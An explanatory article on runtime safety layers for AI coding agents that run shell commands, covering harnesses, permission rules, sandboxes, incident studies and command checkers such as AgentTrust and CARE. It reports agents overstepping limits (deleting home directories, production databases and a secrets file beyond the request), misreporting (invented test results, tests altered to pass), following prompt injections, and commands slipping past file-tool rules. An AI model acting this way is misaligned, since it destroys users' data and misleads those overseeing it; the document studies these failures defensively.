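# Runtime safety layers for AI coding agents that run shell commands

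## How a coding agent comes to run commands on a real machine

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next action. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are widely used examples. These agents edit source files and run shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to compile code, install packages, delete files and control servers. One session can involve hundreds of commands, which usually run on the programmer's own computer with the programmer's access rights. A runtime safety layer is software outside the model that checks, confines, reverses or records these actions while the agent works.

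A coding agent's model produces text, including requests to use tools. As OpenAI explains in its description of a hosted shell tool, the model can only propose commands, and another program has to execute them and return the results. That program is the harness. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

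### One request, followed to the disk and back

Suppose a user working on a C program types "clean the build and run the tests". The harness puts this sentence into a prompt, adds standing instructions and a description of each tool the model may call, and sends it all to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reproduces the description of Codex's shell tool, which has a name, a line of explanation and a few parameters. Only the command is required; the working directory and time limit are optional. The description reads "runs a shell command" and does not specify which commands.

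The model replies with a tool call, in this case to run `make clean && make test`. (`make` is a program that runs the build recipes the user names from a project file called the Makefile.) The harness then determines whether the command may run. Depending on its settings, it asks the user, compares the command with a list of rules, or passes it to a second model that approves or rejects it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the last option, "auto" mode, as the default for interactive sessions in current versions.

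Once the command has permission, the harness starts a shell, the program that interprets command lines, and passes it the text. The shell splits the line at `&&`, finds `make` on the disk and starts it. `make` opens the Makefile, finds the recipe under `clean`, which might read `rm -rf build`, and starts `rm`. For each file, `rm` must request deletion from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk and the network. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call. The kernel removes the file if the user account running the process has permission to change that directory. When the directory is gone, the shell runs `make test`.

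The harness then returns the results to the model. `make` prints the recipe line that it ran, `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, and the tests print their passes and failures. Each program also returns an exit code, a number that is normally 0 for success. The harness collects this output, shortens it if necessary (Claude Code reads back 30,000 characters by default, according to Anthropic's tools reference), appends it to the prompt and queries the model again. If a test failed, the model may call a tool to open a source file, and the loop repeats. It stops when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool.

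*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work this way, lists what can come back to the model: ordinary output, error messages, exit codes, logs, and comparisons of files before and after. In the example, the output shows only that a recipe ran and whether the tests passed. Neither the model nor the user gets a list of the files that `rm` removed unless the model requests one.

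### Whose rights the command has

The kernel's check in that chain is based on user accounts. On Linux and macOS, every process runs under an account, and the processes it starts inherit that account. The user launched the harness, the harness launched the shell, and the shell launched `make`, so `rm` runs under the same account as if the user had typed the command. The kernel has no separate category for "the user's agent". Anthropic's summary of what Claude Code can reach in the terminal is "Any command you could run".

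This includes the user's stored credentials. Programmers keep the private keys that open remote servers as files in their home directories, and they often keep passwords for online services in environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts. The sample code in OpenAI's *Local shell*, the guide to a tool that OpenAI has since replaced, copies the harness's entire environment into every command that the model requests. OpenAI warns that the sample leaves out security checks, but an operating system also copies the environment to new processes by default.

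An ordinary account usually cannot alter the operating system or read other people's files. That offers little protection on a personal laptop, where nearly everything the owner would miss belongs to the owner's account. Giving the agent an account with fewer rights is also difficult. Uploading code to a shared repository requires the key, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that routine work constantly reaches outside the project, as when programs read configuration files from the home directory and package managers write to shared directories.

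### File tools and the shell tool

Most harnesses also provide built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files. The harness runs these tools in its own code, so it can examine each call. Claude Code's Edit tool, for instance, replaces one stretch of text with another, and the harness refuses the edit unless the file contains the old text exactly as the model wrote it. The text must also occur only once, unless the model asks to replace every occurrence, and in many cases the model must have read the file first. Because the file's path is a plain argument to the call, the harness can easily apply a rule such as "never read the file of passwords", and it can save a copy of the file before an edit.

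With the shell tool, the harness starts a program that someone else wrote and does not control the details of what that program does. Even if a rule forbids the Read tool from opening a file, a short Python script can still open it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says that rules against reading or editing a path cover the built-in file tools and a few shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not a script that opens files itself.

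Removing the shell tool would close the gap but make the agent nearly useless, because programming requires more than the fixed set of operations that built-in tools cover. Agent designs are coming to rely more on the shell. Zhong and colleagues cite recent arguments for agents whose only tool is a shell. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code omits its dedicated search tools by default and has the model search with shell commands.

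### What makes a safety layer a runtime layer

To prevent the same harms, developers also train models to avoid destructive actions, and users write instructions, either in the conversation or in a project file that the harness loads into every prompt. These methods influence only which commands the model proposes, while a runtime safety layer controls what happens to a command after the model has proposed it. Anthropic states that permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

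Written instructions are part of the prompt, and when a session grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit an early instruction. A rule in the harness or the kernel still applies. Codex uses both kinds of control. According to Bolin, its harness adds a message to the prompt that explains the sandbox, the environment that limits what a command can reach. The sandbox would still enforce its limits if that message dropped out of the prompt, though the model might propose more commands that the sandbox blocks.

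"Outside the model" means outside the model that does the coding work. So the second model in Claude Code's auto mode is part of the safety layer, even though it is also a language model and can make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Where a safety layer can attach

A safety layer can intervene at several points between a user's request and the deletion of a file, and different information is available at each point.

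The earliest is the harness. A hook is a program that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in the loop. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of a model requesting `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Before running the command, Claude Code sends the tool's name and the full command to a short script, which finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns "deny", so the command never starts. Another hook can examine the result after a command runs. Because the harness holds the conversation, a check at this level can also compare a command with what the user asked for. But it can only tell what a command will do by reading the command itself. Given `make clean`, the filter in Anthropic's example would find no `rm` in the line and would not call the script, even though the recipe does the same sort of deletion.

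The shell is one step below the harness. It replaces variables and wildcards with actual values before it starts a program, so a modified shell could record `rm -rf /home/ana/build` where the harness had only `rm -rf $OUT`. It could not record what a program does without calling the shell, such as when a Python script deletes files through Python's own functions.

The filesystem, the part of the operating system that organises files on a disk, receives every request to open, change or delete a file, whichever program sends it. A safety layer here can act directly on a command's effects by holding back a deletion or keeping the old version, as Zhong and colleagues' experimental filesystem does. Network traffic doesn't go through the filesystem, so if a program reads a private key and sends it to a stranger, the filesystem handles only the read.

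Opening a network connection and starting a process also require system calls, so the kernel has the broadest view of activity on a single machine. Kernel enforcement holds however the command is written, as the University of Vermont stresses in its guide to Claude Code's controls. But the kernel lacks context. Running a test suite can generate an enormous number of system calls, each of which identifies a process and perhaps a path or an address, but never what the user typed. If a program encrypts data before sending it, a kernel monitor can record the destination and the amount of data, but little else.

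Kernel enforcement also applies only to the processes placed under it. Claude Code's shell sandbox, which is off by default, covers shell commands and any processes they start. It does not cover the built-in file tools, hooks, or MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent more tools). In Codex, too, MCP servers must provide their own protection.

A container or a virtual machine can enclose the whole setup, including the harness. A container is a group of processes that has its own restricted view of files, processes and network but shares a kernel with the rest of the computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A safety layer outside the enclosure can cut off the network, or discard the environment and start again, but it has little basis for distinguishing wanted changes from unwanted ones inside. If the user shares the real project folder or a working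 key with the container, the agent can damage the folder or misuse the key.

The last component is the remote service, such as a cloud provider or a company database. It can refuse a request, and it may be the only place where anyone can restore its data. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's saved file states do not extend to remote systems. The service receives a request with a valid credential, but unless the user has issued the agent its own credential, the request may not show whether it came from the agent or the user. The service also has no record of what happened on the laptop beforehand.

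So the user's intention is recorded near the top of the chain, and the effects appear near the bottom. No single attachment point provides both, and much of the engineering in this field is an attempt to combine them.

### Sources of harm, and four problems

Harm can start in three ways. The examples here come from 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. The first is a mistake. An agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not mark the character as literal. The shell also uses `~` for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory. The second is an action beyond the request. A user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model follows them as if the user had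 given them.

Zhong and colleagues count overreach as one kind of wrong action. It needs a different check from simple error. An agent that deletes a home directory by mistake has every reason to recognise the error when it sees the effects, but one that deletes too much in pursuit of its task may see the same effects and find nothing wrong. A check for overreach therefore has to consider what the user asked for. With prompt injection, a check must also allow for an adversary who has made the command look harmless.

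An attack can also work without giving the agent any instructions. Zhong and colleagues describe a project that depends on a malicious package. The agent has good reason to run the standard build command, `cargo build`, because it does what the user wants. But the command also runs the package's build script, which reads the user's private key.

Whatever the source, a runtime safety layer runs into four problems:

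- Some commands are opaque: nobody can determine from their text what they will read, change, delete or send.
- When a command destroys something, it can also destroy the evidence of what was there and how it was lost, including the session log that Claude Code keeps as an ordinary file in the user's home directory.
- Recovery is often partial, since restoring files to an earlier state does not restore a remote database or call back a message already sent.
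- The records that would explain the damage lie scattered among the harness, the operating system and remote services, with nothing that reliably links an effect to the request that caused it.

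## What harm has been recorded, and how often

In August 2026, a coding agent deleted a developer's home directory while testing a safeguard against such deletions. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, was tired of agents leaving files in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own folder in `/tmp` and delete that folder when the agent finished. Fable started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched models, first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

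Opus 4.8 tested whether a deletion aimed at `/tmp` or the home directory would trigger a warning, and the check correctly flagged both as dangerous. The test ended with a cleanup step meant to delete its own leftovers, but that step reused a variable from the test that still held the home directory's path. If the variable was named `target`, the last line would have been something like `rm -rf "$target"`, which looks like routine cleanup unless the reader checks what `target` contains.

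Guillemot stopped the process only after it had deleted 700 GB of data, including a week's work, and he had no daily backup. He recovered most of the data from git, which stores earlier versions of a project's files; nix, a package manager that can rebuild installed software from a written description; and the logs of his agent sessions. The article does not explain how the logs survived. Claude Code normally keeps them in the home directory, so perhaps the deletion had not reached them yet.

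All of this comes from Guillemot's own account, which a news site reported without a statement from Anthropic. The article also speculates that Fable might have caught the reused name if the harness had not switched models.

### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of accidents for their filesystem study, which appeared at the 2026 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, the public fault reports that users file with a software project. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11). Together, the reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked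 for the destructive action.

Researchers worked through 100 reports by hand to define their labels. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. They class 158 reports, a little over half, as incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a path for an attack, and the remaining 83 are weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated impact.

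The impact results cover the 207 incidents and exploits. For each question, the percentages exclude reports that lack the answer, so the denominator varies by question.

Overwriting was the most common harmful operation (44%), for example when an agent replaced source files with placeholder text. Deletion made up 39% and leaking secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project to system files, personal files or credentials. One agent corrupted the settings file while installing an add-on and then deleted the file, so the user lost every server configuration and access token in it.

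In 68% of the reports, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. Users recognised the harm more often than agents did, immediately in 83% of cases and later in 10%. They had not noticed it in the other 8% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Most of these unnoticed cases were credential thefts that security researchers revealed, and some of those were probably demonstrations rather than real losses.

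The harm was unrecoverable in 40% of the reports, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. It was easy to repair in another 31%, typically with one git command, and took substantial effort to repair in the remaining 29%.

For causes, the denominator is all 290 reports, weaknesses included. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Where the fault lay | Cause | Reports |
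|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Wrong action | 130 |
| | Instructions not followed | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | A guardrail failed | 147 |
| | The access policy was too rigid | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | Automatic approval of everything | 80 |
| | An approval prompt that told the user too little | 31 |

The most common wrong action was pursuing the wrong goal (76 reports). For example, agents deleted files that the user wanted archived, or changed a test so that it would pass instead of fixing the program. In 50 reports the agent went beyond the task, and in 27 it misused a tool. In one case of misuse, badly placed quotation marks caused a command to wipe a whole drive. Agents broke an instruction by ignoring it in 38 reports. In 28, they broke one because the harness had dropped it from the prompt while shortening a long session.

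The most common guardrail failure, with 77 cases, was a shell command bypassing a rule written for the file tools. Filters that examine only a command's text accounted for 52 cases, and sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left too much exposed accounted for 41. Rigid policies can also cause harm indirectly, by leading users to turn protections off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Many of the users who approved everything automatically did so to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

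The harness is a contributing factor in more reports than the model is, though this may partly reflect where the reports come from. Someone who finds a flaw in a permission system has an obvious reason to file a GitHub issue, even if no agent has yet done damage through that flaw.

### Why reports do not give a rate

These reports cannot be converted into a rate per session because nobody has published the number of sessions that produced them. Claude Code has more than three times as many reports as Copilot, but that could be because it has more users, longer sessions, or users more inclined to file public issues.

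The count of recorded incidents is also incomplete. People do not report thefts they never noticed, and companies may keep their accidents private. Someone who quickly restores a lost file has little reason to write about it, so the 40% figure for unrecoverable harm is probably too high for accidents in general.

Reports can also be wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compiled 253 incidents involving AI agents of all kinds and compared each with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name. They could not confirm 7, and sources contradicted the other 2. One of those two blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation had found human error.

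After further screening, 199 incidents remained, of which 67 involved coding agents. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused real harm. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker. The usual causes were actions on the wrong target and high-impact actions that nobody had to confirm. The overall count rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but without a count of sessions it is impossible to tell whether agents became more dangerous or just more common.

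### How often agents go wrong when a hazard is present

The chance of harm in a session depends on how often the agent encounters a hazard and how often it then acts on that hazard. An experiment can measure the second rate by planting hazards.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the one its live service relied on, during a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site shared a database. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline. In their version, the user asks for a small bug fix, and the project's test suite recreates a table in the production database, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In a control version, the tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions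 where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 control sessions.

One study used 108 replications built from 96 reported incidents to test five models, which were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (luna and sol). A program checked the final state of the environment and counted a session as harmful if the reported damage had occurred. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed an injected instruction, but it caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker. On the 63 replications that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could run, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

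Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, found much higher rates. Their benchmark has 716 tasks, each in a project with source code, configuration files and a version history, inside a Docker container where commands have real effects. The tasks come in three scenarios:

- In 289 tasks, someone has hidden malicious instructions in a project file or in a tool's output.
- In 186 tasks there is no attacker, but the agent can choose between safe and risky ways to do the job. It might answer a permission error with `chmod -R 777`, which lets every account on the machine read and change the files.
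- In 241 tasks, the request sounds reasonable, but a README file, a comment or a setting in the project shows that carrying it out directly would be unsafe. Resetting a database, for instance, is routine in development and a disaster in production.

A run counts as harmful if a command or tool call matches a harmful pattern listed for that task, or if the run breaks a general rule, such as those against destructive file changes, leaks of sensitive data and unauthorised changes to access rights. A language model also checks each run and can add violations the rules missed, but cannot remove any. The definition is broad enough that recommending an unsafe action can count.

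Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest harm rate, 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. The other eleven models were versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen3.5, Kimi, MiniMax and Ling. Most had rates between 70% and 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 84.7%. These rates exclude harmless runs in which the model failed at the task or refused it when a safe way existed. Over all its runs, Opus 4.6 caused harm in about 47%, finished the task safely in 31%, justifiably refused in 8%, and failed or refused needlessly in the rest.

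The harm rate was highest in the scenario with warnings in the project, at 82.5% across models. The presence of an attacker made little difference to the rate, which was 70.1% with hidden instructions and 68.3% when only the agent's own choices could cause harm. In 9% of its harmful runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the danger and stopped only after the damage was done.

Every SABER task contains a hazard, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The models also ran in a simple hand-written loop rather than a commercial harness. When Hu and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks in two other harnesses, the average harm rate was similar (67.8% and 68.0%, compared with 70.5% in the original loop).

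### Doing more than the user asked

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of harness mattered a great deal. It studied harmless requests that an agent can complete without exceeding its authority. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and a file called `.env.old`, which looks stale but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live service. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, including `.env.old`.

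The researchers call an action overeager if the user has not authorised it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads from a sensitive place such as the folder of private keys. Each of their 500 scenarios contains traps, which are fixed rules that detect particular overeager actions. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. They included a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. They tested four products and six models in about 7,500 runs. The table gives the share of overeager runs for the three models they tested in all four products. They tested the other three (gpt-5.3-codex, gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash) in only some of the products.

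| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands asking before it continues. OpenHands still completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the other products did.

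The higher rates are probably somewhat inflated. When people rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were false alarms. All of them came from one type of trap, which is also among those triggered most often in the more permissive products. The benchmark also leaves out approval classifiers such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which might have stopped some of these actions.

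Agents also overreach more often when the prompt doesn't state what the user permits, though it is unclear how much more. On 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 3.9% of runs when the prompt included an explicit statement of what the user permitted, and in 15.8% when it didn't. With GLM-4.6, the rate rose from 0.0% with the statement to 17.1% without it. But when the researchers varied other features of the scenarios at the same time, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

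### Finished work, unsafe run

The run that deleted `.env.old` also removed the rubbish, so it passed the check for completing the task. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) measured how often a run both completes its task and causes harm. They started with 76 office and project tasks, each with a required deliverable such as a manual, and made 328 cases from them. Each case had attacker-written content in one place: the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's stored memory or an external tool. They ran every case in four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), each with five models (Qwen3.7-Plus, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5).

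The researchers checked the deliverable and the agent's safety separately. For safety, they searched the agent's messages, its tool calls, the files and the records of the services it contacted for signs of unsafe behaviour that they had specified in advance. They counted a prohibited attempt as unsafe even if it had no consequence.

Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) were unsafe, and 4,344 of those (97%) still passed the completion check. For some tasks, passing required little more than a readable file, so some of the deliverables may have been poor. Still, a user who checked only whether the requested file had arrived would have missed nearly all of the unsafe runs. Every case involved an attacker, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often accidents happen.

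### Ordinary sessions

Measuring how often harm occurs in everyday use requires data from real sessions rather than designed tests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. The logs come from developers who published their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory or opted into a public collection called SWE-chat. Where the logs identify the product, it is most often Claude Code or Cursor. The SpecStory logs do not record the model. In SWE-chat, nearly all responses for which the model was identified came from Claude models.

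The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find and classify 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, for instance when an agent claimed to have fixed something that was still broken. Another 8.4% (1,361 episodes) involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, the agent rewrote a project's git history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. In another, it finalised a software release without confirmation.

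Eleven cases of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. Easily reversed damage occurred in at most one session in 15. These figures are the closest any of these studies come to a rate per session, but the one for hard-to-reverse damage is very uncertain. When Tang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's severity labels with those of human experts on 100 episodes, only 64% agreed. A random sample of 100 would most likely contain no hard-to-reverse damage, so the comparison hardly tests the category that matters most. If just 1% of the episodes GPT-5.4 labelled "easily reversed" were in fact hard to reverse, the count of severe cases would more than double.

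The method also misses any harm that the developer did not object to in the chat. It would not count a stolen key, or a deleted file that the developer restored without comment or never missed. The data also does not cover private company projects or the databases and servers their agents can reach. SWE-chat has since grown to more than three times its original number of sessions, according to *SWE-chat* (2026), so a recount could use much more data.

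Severe damage in these logs is far rarer than harm in the benchmarks, even with a generous allowance for missed cases. This is partly because most sessions probably contain no serious hazard and the benchmarks also count attempts and minor violations, but also because developers were watching the agents. Where the logs show how an episode ended, the agent changed course after the developer objected 91% of the time and corrected itself unprompted only 3% of the time. In the remaining episodes, the developer took over. The figure of one in 1,900 therefore describes supervised agents and may not hold for agents working alone.

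## Why a command's text does not show what it will do

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same command in two hypothetical workspaces that differ only in their Makefiles. In one, the `clean` recipe deletes `build/`, which the second `make` recreates. In the other, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, so the source code and the project's history are gone before the compiler starts.

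What a command does depends on its text, on the code it invokes and on the state of the machine when it runs:

effect = f(command, code, state)

The code includes Makefile recipes, scripts, installed packages and compiled programs. The state includes the files on the disk, the current directory, the environment variables and whatever a remote server would send back. A checker that reads only the command has one of the three inputs, so it must give the same answer in both workspaces. Allowing `make clean` would delete the source code in one workspace, while blocking it would prevent routine cleanup in the other. Better rules or a more capable model reading the same command would not help, because the missing information is not in the text.

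A command is opaque when its text leaves open at least two effects that call for different decisions. If the effects didn't have to call for different decisions, nearly every command would be opaque. For example, `ls` prints different names in different folders, but an approver doesn't need to know which names it will print. A command can also be partly opaque. The text of `rm -rf build` shows which folder it will delete but not what the folder contains, which may include the only copy of a dataset.

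### What the shell changes before a program starts

Some of the uncertainty comes from the shell, which fills in wildcards and variables before it starts a program. It also replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with the path of the user's home directory.

The tilde accident mentioned earlier is probably one that a Claude Code user reported in November 2025. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the agent had created a directory named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it by running `rm -rf ~`, without quotation marks around the tilde. `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the right directory.

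A different mistake had the same result in December 2025. A user asked Claude Code to tidy an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes the log, in which Claude afterwards identified the last item as the user's entire home directory. The Japanese technology site @IT, summarising Docker's series, reports that the user lost documents, family photographs and the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Deleting the keychain also removed Claude Code's credentials, so the tool could no longer connect to its servers.

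A third developer reported in October 2025 that an `rm -rf` starting from the root directory deleted every file he owned. He had left permission prompts on. Docker blames the permission system for failing to detect how the command would expand before he approved it. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in showing that permission checks fail, but the commands alone explain the damage in the November and December cases.

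The tilde is a mild form of the problem because its meaning is predictable. A checker can expand it just as the shell does, and a knowledgeable person reading either command would have stopped it. Variables are harder to check. A line like `rm -rf "$target"`, as in the deletion of Guillemot's home directory, does not show where `target` points, so a checker needs the variable's value at that moment to judge the line.

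### Opaque to the user, the harness or the agent

The user, the harness and the agent have different information, so a command can be opaque to one of them and clear to another.

The user usually has only the approval prompt to judge a command by. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Even a user who knows the project well may not have read that script, especially if the agent has just written it.

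The harness has the command and the conversation, and it could read `setup.py` before running it. But the command filters that ship with harnesses match the command's text against patterns and do not inspect the code the command will run.

The agent is the best placed of the three to judge what a command will do before it runs. It may have written the script itself, and it can read the file, though reading a compiled program tells it little. Afterwards, it has little information beyond the command's output. In one of the 290 reports, an agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

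An opaque command, whose text doesn't show what it will do, is easily confused with one that is hard to read. `python3 setup.py` is easy to read but opaque, because its effects depend on the code in `setup.py`. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt from a session in which the user wanted to replace one word in one file. The proposed command checks that the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, replaces the word with `sed -i`, which edits the file in place, and searches the file to confirm the change. Many users would struggle to follow this command, but its text shows everything it will do.

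More time, clearer formatting or a model that explains commands in plain English would help with the Codex prompt but not with `python3 setup.py`. Unless the model reads the script, it can only guess at anything beyond "this runs a script".

### Pattern rules

The simplest text check is a list of rules, each of which pairs a pattern with a decision to allow the command, deny it or ask the user. One rule might allow `ls`, for example, while another denies anything that begins with `git`. In a paper published in September 2026, Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules for shell commands in six harnesses:

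| Harness | Default rules | Lines of code behind them | Patterns users can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 150 | not public | wildcards |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 | regular expressions |
| Codex CLI | 120 | 4,700 | prefixes |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 | regular expressions |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 | wildcards |
| Cursor | none | none | wildcards, only to allow |

(A regular expression is a more flexible kind of text pattern than a wildcard.)

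A larger rule set does not solve the basic problem. In some of the 52 filter failures among the 290 reports, an agent that could not run one command used another to get the same effect. In others, a command on the allow list did more than the rule's author expected. Attackers in one report used the arguments of an allowed command to write files and run their own code. Matching is even harder when shell syntax joins several commands on one line.

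### AgentTrust

More elaborate checkers try to interpret the text before applying rules to it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that first turns encoded or disguised text back into plain commands, using nine rewriting steps that never execute anything. It then compares the original and every rewritten version with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, and keeps the most severe verdict (allow, warn, block, or refer to a person). If nothing matches, it allows the action. It can also suggest a safer command, such as `chmod 755`, which lets only a folder's owner change its contents, in place of `chmod 777`.

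Yang tested AgentTrust on 300 actions he had labelled himself, including shell commands, file operations and network requests. With rules alone, it gave the right verdict on 95.0%. It failed to stop 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and it flagged 2.3% of the safe ones. The median check took 1.72 milliseconds. A plain blocklist of 50 patterns flagged no safe actions but missed 88.4% of the dangerous ones.

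These 300 actions also guided the development of the rules, so the high score is unsurprising. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on them, and a later one with 86 rules scored 97.7%.

Yang then wrote 630 more scenarios after freezing the rules, but when a scenario exposed a gap, he added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. AgentTrust missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions in this set, compared with 85.2% for the blocklist. The paper gives its overall accuracy as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another. Because Yang added rules to fit the scenarios, neither accuracy figure indicates how AgentTrust would do on unfamiliar commands. The set is more useful for comparing versions of AgentTrust. Without the rewriting steps, AgentTrust missed 15.7% of the dangerous actions.

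### CARE

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, kept the commands they used for tuning apart from those in their main test, so their results are more informative. Their checker handles one shell command at a time:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, without running any of it.
2. It parses the result into a tree of programs, arguments, operators and redirections (instructions to send output to a file). If parsing fails and the text contains strong signs of danger, it blocks the command.
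3. It classifies the action on a scale from harmless reading to destruction, and adds points for risky options.
4. It works out which files the command names, expanding the home directory and following links, and whether the command reads or writes them. Reading `/etc/os-release`, which identifies the operating system, scores low. Adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which shells run at login, scores high. Files that hold secrets score high even for reading.
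5. It compares the command with 139 patterns. Of these, 123 come from MITRE ATT&CK and GTFOBins, two public catalogues of attack techniques, and the researchers wrote the other 16. A match with a catalogued pattern counts for more than a match with one of their own.

The parse, the type of action, the paths and the patterns each produce a score between 0 and 1, and CARE combines them:

risk = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

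CARE lets a command run if it scores below 0.15 and blocks it at 0.35 or above. Between those scores, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough alone, such as access to a secret file. It sends the rest to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with instructions to block when unsure. One test command arranged for a script to run when the shell closed. It scored 0.60 for the type of action and 0 for everything else, which gives a total of 0.18. The model classified it as an attempt to keep access to the machine and blocked it.

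The main test had 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. CARE blocked 75.9% of the dangerous commands and 0.9% of the safe ones, and took 2.32 milliseconds on average. Without the language model, it blocked the same share of dangerous commands in 0.34 milliseconds, but blocked six safe commands instead of three. When the same model judged every command without the rest of CARE, it blocked 67.3% of the dangerous commands and 11.3% of the safe ones.

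Stricter settings catch more dangerous commands but soon block too many safe ones. When Liu and colleagues lowered the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version without the model, that version caught 96.8% of the dangerous commands but also blocked 23.1% of the safe ones.

Even at the default setting, more than half of CARE's blocks would be mistakes if only 1% of commands were dangerous. Liu and colleagues calculate that, out of 10,000 commands at that rate, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block 90 harmless ones.

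CARE also performed worse outside the main test. It blocked 8% to 13% of commands in three further samples of safe commands, some chosen because they contain alarming words. Liu and colleagues then had Qwen3-Coder-30B write 600 commands for attack tasks and ran them in a container. Without a checker, 74.8% succeeded. With CARE's fixed rules, 37.3% succeeded, but adding the language model raised this to 52.5% because the model approved some commands that the rules had flagged. They suggest that the model may have approved these commands because it had also written them.

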